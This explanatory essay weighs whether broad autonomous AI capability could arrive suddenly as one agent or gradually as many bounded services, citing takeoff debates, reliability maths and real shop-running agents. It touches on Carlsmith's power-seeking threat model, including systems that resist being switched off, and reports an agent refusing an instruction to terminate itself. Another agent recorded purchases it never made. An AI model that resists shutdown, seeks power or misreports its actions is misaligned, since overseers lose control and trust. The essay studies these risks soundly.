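# Whether broad autonomous capabilities make the rapid emergence of general AI plausible

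## What would count as the rapid emergence of general AI?

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people or better, whether as one system or several working together. Researchers disagree about how quickly it might arrive and what form it would take. Some expect a unified agent, meaning one AI system that combines many capabilities to pursue a goal over long periods. They think such an agent could appear soon after its component skills exist. Others share the view in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), that general capability comes from a growing collection of AI services with no single agent at the centre. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes an AI service as delivering a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded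 time. Translating a document is a service in this sense, even if it takes broad knowledge of the world.

A unified agent asked to run a small company for a year would get the bank account, the passwords and an instruction to make a profit. It would read the sales figures, set prices, hire staff and negotiate with suppliers. In November it would still be working from a plan it had made in February and revised since. With separate AI services, a human owner would keep the plan and ask one service for a demand forecast and another for a price list, and each would stop once it had delivered. The two companies might sell the same goods at the same profit, but only the unified agent would pursue the year-long goal itself.

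*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested a version of this job by putting single agents in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with no customers and $1 million in cash. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting balance, and only in their best runs. None did as well as a program that followed fixed rules. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about later ones.

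Real businesses have also blurred the line between the two forms. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, puts AI agents in charge of actual shops and cafés. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how a lead agent acts as chief executive, sub-agents handle procurement, logistics and customer messages, and people do the physical work. This is orchestration, in which one AI system divides up a job, assigns the parts to other systems and combines the results. Because the lead agent keeps the goal of making a profit from month to month, Andon's businesses are closer to a unified agent with services attached than to Drexler's picture. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the single agent by simulating an online retailer that agents run collectively, each in a standing role with its own responsibilities and information.

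### How a model comes to act

Today, both kinds of company would run on the same technology. Developers first train a large neural network to predict what comes next in a huge amount of general data, mostly text and code. This pretraining produces a base model (also called a foundation model), which has some knowledge of nearly every subject but hasn't been trained for a particular task. Developers then train it further on tasks, rewarding outputs such as answers that people rate highly or code that passes its tests.

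The model still only produces output, so developers connect it to tools and memory to let it act. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. In *YC-Bench* (2026), another simulated startup, the model is instructed in writing to act as chief executive of a firm with eight employees for one year. It browses a market of contracts, accepts one, assigns employees to it, starts the work and moves the clock forward, then repeats the process. Chen and colleagues supplied 34 tools and a business database of 19 tables, and the strongest agents wrote their own programs to forecast customer losses and future cash. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, its memory usually consists of notes that it saves and can search later.

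Developers can add or remove the tools and notes without retraining the model, so the same base model can be used both in a translation service that stops after one document and in an agent that runs a shop for a year.

### Breadth, planning, action and autonomy

Descriptions of a "general" system tend to combine four properties. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do well. Planning is choosing what to do by working out what each option would lead to. Action is changing something in the world. Autonomy is the ability to plan and carry out a long task with little human help.

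In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives examples showing that broad capability, planning and action can occur separately. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans, but it models only the game. A thermostat acts without planning. A language model like GPT-3 may write an excellent business plan on request, and could do the same for a hundred different industries, but it does not choose its words in order to make a business succeed. Carlsmith does not count this as planning, though he adds that a model's output may not reveal whether it planned internally.

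Andon's vending machine has operated autonomously for a long time, but in a narrow job. After it had run for a year, Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg he doubted humans could do much better. That performance did not carry over to a wider job. When about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent requests to an Andon agent called Vendo, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

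A shop in San Francisco illustrates the reverse case, in which an agent has breadth and can act but has patchy autonomy. Andon gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff told it to search its memory for its own rules. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model available by then, so some of these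 lapses may be specific to that model rather than typical of AI agents.

Zeng and colleagues describe a stage beyond agents that finish long tasks, in which a group of agents sets its own strategy and keeps an organisation running and profitable. Their simulated retailer kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns when it had explicit long-term guidance, so the researchers supplied part of the long-term thinking.

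Carlsmith needed a definition for a narrower purpose, which was to pick out the systems that could endanger humanity. An "APS" system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
- Agentic planning: it uses models of the world to draw up plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
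- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if, for example, it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its planning. Power matters here because it is an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing for the sake of almost any final goal. Carlsmith based his argument on this definition, and the argument led him, in a 2022 update, to put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 10%.

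An APS system is not the same as general AI. A system that surpassed everyone at hacking and persuasion but was mediocre at accountancy could be APS without being general. General AI could also take the form of a collection of services that did every office job in the world, and these would not be APS if none of them made plans that took power into account. Carlsmith's definition of APS doesn't require a unified agent. The advanced capability can come from many smaller systems interacting, a planner can consist of parts that do not plan, and a system that plans only when someone gives it a task still counts.

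Strategic awareness is the hardest of the three to observe. Vendo refused when a *Fortune* employee told it to terminate itself and return control to a human. It had also rejected a forged letter that another journalist used to try to trick it. The refusal to terminate could have been an attempt to protect its position, but an agent trained to turn down suspicious instructions would have rejected both.

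### Three meanings of "rapid"

People expected general AI to arrive suddenly, as a single agent, before any of these systems existed. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, developed the idea of a single system that improves itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. Drexler replied that AI improves through research and development, a set of loosely connected technical tasks that services could automate one by one without a self-rewriting agent.

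Drexler did not expect this to be slow, and the same report raises the prospect of the "relatively rapid emergence of systems with broad portfolios of capabilities", potentially including autonomous planning and action. He thought this prospect made extreme risk (human extinction or people's permanent loss of control over their future) more credible. "Relatively rapid" does not specify a pace, and people use such words to mean at least three different things.

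A jump above the earlier trend would count as one form of rapid emergence. If a score had been rising by five points a year and then rose by thirty in one year, that year's gain would equal six years of progress at the old rate.

Rapid emergence can also mean that little calendar time passes between weak and strong systems, regardless of the earlier trend. Andon went from one vending machine to AI-run shops and a Swedish café in about twelve months. A steep exponential curve counts as rapid in this sense, even without a sudden jump.

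People also call progress rapid when AI takes little time to go from automating a few tasks to automating nearly all of them. Researchers use "takeoff" for a similar period, which ends when AI exceeds people at nearly all human work. Petersson makes a rough guess of this kind, giving AI zero years to replace the people who run a vending operation, two for something like Walmart and five for health care. Lichtenberg attributes the gaps to regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world, not to intelligence. These would be bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become.

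Progress that is steady on one measure can be sudden on another. Suppose a firm has 100 regular tasks. Ten take a skilled person less than an hour, eighty are spread evenly between 8 and 40 hours, and ten take about 1,000 hours. AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Suppose this horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, and the firm hands each task to AI as soon as the horizon reaches it. This last assumption is generous, because AI fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

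| Month | Time horizon (hours) | Tasks automated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 24 | 16 | 30 |
| 30 | 32 | 70 |
| 36 | 64 | 90 |
| 60 | 1,024 | 100 |

The horizon stays on its trend throughout, but the firm's staff would see no change for 18 months and then see AI take over eighty tasks in the next 18. Whether takeoff at this firm was quick also depends on the chosen endpoint, because AI needs another two years to take over the last ten tasks. Bankruptcy creates a similar threshold in *CEO-Bench*, where slightly better judgement near the break-even point can separate a company that fails from one that grows for 500 days. A claim that AI advanced suddenly or smoothly therefore means little without a stated measure.

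### Speed and form together

General AI could emerge quickly or slowly, and as one system or many. In the scenario Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, one system goes from weak to dominant in perhaps months or less, leaving people little time to correct a mistake in its goals. Drexler's scenario can be just as fast, but general capability arrives across thousands of bounded systems. AI services automate AI research, which produces better services, and people still choose what to do with them.

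If emergence were slow and unified, Luna's successors would take on a shop, then a chain, then a hospital over a couple of decades, and the public would see their failures along the way. If it were slow and distributed, companies would buy AI services one department at a time, much as they have bought software, and wait for regulators and machinery before adopting the rest.

Evidence about the speed of AI progress settles little about the form it will take, and vice versa. A year of record test scores is evidence about speed, but the result could be a unified agent or a collection of services. The popularity of systems in which a lead agent directs sub-agents is evidence about form, and is compatible with any speed. The form may also change partway if someone assembles a unified agent from existing services. Slower or less unified paths can also be dangerous. Carlsmith put less weight than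 many earlier writers on extremely rapid escalation and on one actor coming to dominate the world, but still thought the risk was substantial.

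## Why might planning, action and broad ability combine suddenly?

Base models already have broad abilities, and software that runs their commands lets them act. People who expect a unified agent to appear suddenly think one small further change could make this combination far more capable. They cite human evolution, jobs that an AI can't do until it gains one missing ability, and the way small gains in reliability can greatly improve performance on long tasks.

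### The human precedent

Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and a fairly recent common ancestor, yet only humans built cities and rockets. If a modest biological change had such large effects, a modest change to an AI system might too. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and rejects a fuller version of this argument. In that version, evolution slowly built brains that learn much faster than evolution can change them, and humans then developed abilities beyond those evolution had directly given them. By analogy, training would at some point produce an AI system that gains abilities faster than training can add them.

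Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about such scenarios on a blog in late 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can undercut most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.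 He asked why a small team of AI minds would be any different.

Yudkowsky argued that human brains took over and Engelbart did not because they differed in how much early wins helped them win again and how quickly their output fed back into their own improvement. Engelbart's software helped his staff write more software but did not change their brains. An AI that improved its own way of learning would not have that limit.

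Hanson told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that the best available locomotive has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total gain (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, 2019). He described a similar pattern in every academic field, where the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He also interpreted the research on human uniqueness as tracing language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in architecture.

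That last point supports Yudkowsky as much as Hanson. Several modest improvements still produced a species that dominates the planet, and developers who made comparable changes to an AI system might not recognise their importance either. Hanson also predicted that AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks implausible, but his claim about small pieces doesn't depend on it, since many small pieces can add up quickly if enough people work on them.

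In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects general AI to come from a learning method that nobody has found yet, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He infers that such a method exists from the human brain. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a small genome, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times. Eight billion people share more or less the same brain design, and a person can become an industrial designer without needing a new kind of brain. Byrnes thinks an AI with the right learning method would pick up new work in the same way, so broad ability, planning and action would arrive together.

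Byrnes expects takeoff to be extremely quick. Once the new method did anything impressive, he guesses, it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario that also has a sharp takeoff but assumes millions of person-years of research. He estimates that the research would take between zero and two calendar years, even if AI does nothing to improve itself. He also guesses that training would need something like a single gaming graphics card, so a small group could do it, and that early versions would look useless next to existing language models, which would leave the public with little warning.

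All of this depends on language models lacking something that more training and better tools can't supply. Byrnes states this as his belief without arguing for it there. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, though he lists a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader replied that language models also have a simple core that would fit in a 30-page guide, but still took many years of research. The reader thought developers might combine a new method with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period.

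In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) objected to using human evolution as a precedent. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so that ability could stay near zero for millions of years and then rise quickly as a side effect of something else. Engineers select for usefulness at every stage, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be the most useful one they could make at that point and would be very unlike a chimpanzee. He also argued that a slightly worse version of something usually comes first because it is easier to build. If a slightly worse general AI had nearly the same impact, it would transform the world before the better version arrived. He accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

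Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still feel very fast. The world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, whereas a doubling now takes about two decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. His reply to the evolution argument works best for abilities that developers can measure and train for directly, such as writing code that passes its tests. It is weaker for abilities that are hard to score during training, such as running a company well for a year. These might therefore appear as side effects, as science did in humans.

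### The missing part

A job may need several abilities at once, in which case an AI can't do it reliably until it has the last one. Suppose a bookkeeping job has five parts: reading invoices, matching them to payments, writing to suppliers, recording the results, and remembering from month to month which disputes are still open. An AI succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first four but only 5% of the time at the memory part. If the job needs all five and the failures are independent, the AI completes it on about 5% of attempts. Perfecting the first four parts would barely change that, but raising the memory part to 95% would raise the success rate for the whole job to 91%. If memory were also the missing ability in procurement and customer service, the same improvement would make the AI capable of all three jobs at once.

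Companies can use AI before it can do the last part, with a person keeping track of the disputes while AI does the rest. This is an everyday example of Christiano's slightly worse version. If the five parts take equal time, the firm has already saved four-fifths of the labour by the time AI memory is good enough to do the last one. The remaining economic jump is then fairly small, but the jump in autonomy is larger because a person no longer follows every case.

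Missing abilities also tend to develop gradually. Luna, Andon's shop-running agent, already had a searchable memory but did not always use it unprompted. Later agents may search their notes at the right moment more often, without any single date on which they gain a working memory.

Byrnes thinks today's AI is missing something larger than this. He compares current systems to people who could do parts of founding a company but needed angels to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. A gradualist could answer that AI has advantages, such as speed and easy copying, that developers will use to make up for whatever is missing well before AI matches people. Byrnes replies that smooth progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and that gradualists can't keep switching from one proposed bottleneck to another. He can't think of one that would let the brain-like AI he has in mind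 do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Language models do have such bottlenecks. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes points to their reliance on data and computing power. He argues that a brain-like method would not share this reliance, but that is a guess until somebody builds one.

People have also misidentified missing parts. GPT-3, released in 2020, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and proposed training a similar-sized model that reads text in both directions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, once Google had scaled it up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so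 the missing part was scale. Hanson made a broader version of this point in 2019. He said he would be very surprised if a researcher with wide experience of AI claimed that one more advance would unlock everything, because such researchers know how many simplifying assumptions lie behind each success.

### Reliability over long tasks

An agent that has every ability a job needs can still fail by making too many small mistakes. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the hundredth power.

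| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a general formula for how long a task an agent can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the agent can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps at an overall success rate of s. Dividing the error rate by ten therefore lets it complete tasks roughly ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it would let an agent that usually fails at 100-step tasks usually complete them.

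The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a horizon of 10 hours would complete a 10-hour task half the time, a 20-hour task 25% of the time and a one-hour task 93% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this formula, high reliability is possible only on tasks much shorter than the horizon. A task can be at most about a seventh as long as the horizon for 90% success, a seventieth for 99%, and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%.

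Ord compared this curve with results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. It fitted about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. It somewhat overestimated performance at high reliability, putting the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found it was between a sixth and a quarter. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that geometric decay, the step-by-step equivalent of Ord's curve, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped sharply past a threshold, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length.

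Ord's formula also limits how sudden the effect of reliability can be. The horizon has to grow about 22-fold, or nearly four and a half doublings, for success on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%. That takes about two and a half years at seven months per doubling, the rate Ord took from METR's early data, and around 16 months at twice that pace. This is fast for an employer, but it leaves time to see the change coming.

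### Errors that spread and errors that agents repair

These calculations assume that failures are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had the knowledge and the plan they needed, and nearly all got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model's accuracy (Qwen3-32B) fell below 50% within 15 turns.

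The researchers then varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Using a larger model did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

An agent that corrects its own mistakes is much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose it makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.5% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and success over 100 steps rises from under 1% to 61%. If it fixes 98% of them, success reaches 90%. The agent could make these gains by learning to check its work, without getting any better at the work itself. Weak checking may therefore be what limits agents on many long jobs at once, and improving it is probably the best case for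 a sudden change in what agents can do. So far, checking seems to have improved gradually. When Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs, they found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with twenty disks. Their system gave every move to a separate call to a language model, then kept sampling answers until one led all the others by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the vote picks the right answer with this probability:

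1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead at every step gives about a one-in-three chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%. The actual system completed more than a million steps without a mistake, and relatively small models were enough.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers could specify the steps in advance and each step has one right answer. Voting would not help a manager set prices if every copy of the model made the same misjudgement. Each call in this system did one tiny, bounded task, and no agent held the overall goal. This is closer to Drexler's services than to a unified agent, so better reliability over long tasks doesn't necessarily favour a unified agent.

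It is harder to tell whether ordinary agents recover from errors. People seem to, since in METR's data they completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours, where Ord's formula would predict less than 1%. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape value below 1 means that the rate falls, and Hamilton got about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. This suggested that AI agents also become less likely to fail as a task goes on, though the effect is weaker than in people. Ord accepted this and dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

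Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent never recovers from errors and has a constant failure rate on each task. Half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent's overall success rate halves at a task length of about 2.6 hours but takes another 7.4 hours to halve again, so its failure rate appears to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. So long tasks can be harder from the start, and we can't distinguish this from errors that build up along the way using success rates alone.

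The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does, and the two fit the data about equally well. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, so nobody can say with confidence how far agents are from being able to do it.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Researchers have already argued at length about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, while their training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of such cases and suggested that further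 scaling might produce more.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent sudden jumps in ability come from the researchers' choice of metric. A test that accepts only a fully correct sum gives no credit for four right digits out of five. If a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets a five-digit answer right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The 100-step task follows the same arithmetic with more steps. According to *Quanta Magazine* (2024), when the three researchers scored addition by the sequence of correct digits instead, performance improved gradually and predictably with model size.

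Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers that could be partly right.

Later work partly supports both views. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear when a model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, reaches a tipping point. They still found this tipping point when they used continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some improved smoothly with scale and others jumped. The results fell into two clusters, roughly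 runs that had learned the skill and runs that had not, and the chance of a run falling into the better cluster changed continuously as models grew. A company that can afford only one very large training run could therefore see a leap even if the odds of success had been rising steadily for years.

These experiments covered narrow skills such as arithmetic, grammar and multiple-choice questions. They make it plausible that a single ability can appear abruptly in a new model, but none tested whether planning, action and broad ability could all do so at once.

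## How could a collection of AI services be generally intelligent?

If the work can be divided, general AI doesn't require one system that combines planning, action and broad ability. A company with enough specialists can build an airliner, though no single person could, and if it lacks an expert on some new material, it can hire or train one. Drexler argues that a collection of AI services could be general in much the same way.

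### From tasks to generality

His argument starts with how developers make AI systems. They choose a task, decide what counts as doing it well, and train a system until it does. The resulting service performs the task for a client, who may be a person or another program. Developing a service itself consists of tasks, such as interpreting a request, proposing a design, testing the result and upgrading it later. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do these too. The collection would then include a service that develops new services. This service would train a new system or connect several existing ones when no existing service could do a task. The collection could therefore take on any task, even if no single service could.

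In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", serves the same purpose as the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He avoided the term "AGI" because people who hear it tend to imagine an agent.

The argument shows that if AI learns to do all human tasks one by one, nobody has to build a unified agent first. It assumes that AI will learn all these tasks, so it can't show that this will happen, or when.

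One objection is that all the generality has simply moved into the service that develops services, since it must understand any request. Drexler answers that development is also divided among narrower services, which build and improve one another. He calls the resulting regress "loopy, not infinite". This works only to the extent that hard problems break into parts that separate systems can solve. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, asked how a service could predict the social disruption a new technology would cause, with so few past cases to learn from. Dai suspected that this would take a general-purpose reasoner, which could then replace many of the narrower services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how such services would work and was extrapolating from AI progress so far.

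### Learning and competence

I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Drexler thinks such definitions confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert for solving hard problems. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve them. Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but AI developers separate them routinely:

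| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and performing | Happen together | Can be separate |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Unavoidable | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Copying a file |

A translation service could be better than any human translator even if it couldn't learn new words while in use. Its developers could collect corrections from a million users, train a new version on them, test it and release it. Because each version stays fixed, they would know that people were using the same system they had tested.

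Shah objected that a system can also learn or plan after its training ends, for instance by using an external memory. Today's agents do this. The model behind Luna, Andon's shop-running agent, could stay fixed while Luna's notes changed, and the notes affected what Luna did. Testing the model alone would not reveal how the agent would behave with a year of notes. An operator could restore the separation between learning and doing tasks by erasing the notes after each task, but an agent that runs a shop is useful partly because it remembers.

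### An intelligence explosion without a self

Drexler expects AI services, rather than Good's self-improving machine, to take over the separate tasks of AI research, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything. Progress on one helps with the others, so AI as a whole can improve faster and faster.

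He calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and says its pace has "no obvious limits". A self-improving agent would need all the same research skills, and its developers would also have to combine them in one autonomous system. Before they managed that, they would probably have AI that was good at parts of AI research, which they could use immediately.

Drexler gave an early example in his London talk. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings for training a neural network would need human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" DeepMind researchers then published a method that chose these settings better than people did.

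A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* credited Drexler with having forecast for many years that a singularity, a period of runaway technological change, would come in 2026. But the commenter thought he had been wrong about the form AI would take, because GPT-4 was more unified than his writing had led people to expect.

Drexler also argues that human oversight need not slow basic research. Requiring people to approve every experiment would cause delays, but they could instead set the goals and inspect the products from outside the research loop. Better algorithms do not affect the outside world until someone uses them in an application. This kind of oversight avoids delays only if people can inspect the products as fast as they arrive. Otherwise, they must either slow the research or let more products through unchecked.

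### Optimising for a bounded task

Drexler expects that the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less likely it is to find strange and dangerous plans, whereas many writers on AI risk worry that harder optimisation makes such plans more likely. Similarly, a race car can't carry a load of passengers because engineers optimised it for speed.

Suppose developers score a translation system on quality, minus one point for each unit of computing it uses. A component that plans driving routes adds nothing to the quality and uses two units, so removing it raises the score by two. Any computation spent on plans to gain power would lower the score in the same way. This reasoning holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and side effects. An instruction to make as much money as possible has no such limits, so stronger optimisation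 could make a system's behaviour broader.

Drexler predicted that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path", but base models now do both. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's 2019 report for neglecting such models. They changed the economics of specialisation because a company that trains one model for thousands of tasks pays for most of the training once. Including abilities that translation doesn't need may therefore cost less than training a separate translation model.

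A weaker version of the claim still holds, since a base model given a page to translate will normally just translate it. But efficiency has not removed the model's other abilities, so its narrow behaviour now depends on its training and instructions.

A reader of Shah's summary asked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would eventually try to get more computing power from the outside world if it kept training at Go. The reader thought it could become vastly superhuman without doing so, and wondered how much less bounded a task could be before a system started seeking outside resources. Running a shop is much less bounded than Go, and extra money or computing power would often help.

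### A group need not act as one agent

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising its expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Each x is a possible outcome, p is its probability, and u(x) measures how much the agent prefers it. Drexler describes a common assumption that highly capable AI systems will be rational in this sense and that a group of them will behave like one large rational agent.

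He argues that the conditions are easy to meet. A program that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it can't contradict itself. A translation service could be perfectly rational in this sense and have no preferences about anything beyond the text it translates.

A group of rational agents also need not be rational as a group, as an old voting paradox shows. Suppose three services rank three aircraft designs:

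- Service 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Service 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Service 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose several AI services each rank three designs, A, B and C, consistently. If the services vote on two designs at a time, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. No utility function can produce these choices, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. Drexler thinks conflict between services can be useful. One service might propose designs while another looks for faults in them, and the client could consult the critic separately.

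This shows that a group of services need not act as one agent, but it still could. Many companies pursue profit for decades even though the people in them have conflicting aims. Drexler accepts that people could build a unified agent out of services, and that a collection of services could come to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

### Matching tasks to services

A collection of thousands of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggests a method that neural networks already use for words, images and products. They represent each item as a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar vectors. A computer can then compare a task's vector q with a service's vector k:

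similarity = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for language, chemistry and images, and a client wants to translate a German chemistry manual. The vector for this task might be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Service | Vector | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry translator | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.99 |
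| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Predictor of molecular properties | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Photo labeller | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The task goes to the chemistry translator. In practice, vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, but the search is still fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that found 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

He pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. If no service covers a task, the collection passes it to a slower service that trains a new system to do it. If that fails, the task goes to a broader and more expensive service that does original research. The first client has to wait and pay for the new service, while later clients can use it at once. Each service can cover a small range of tasks as long as the collection can keep adding more services.

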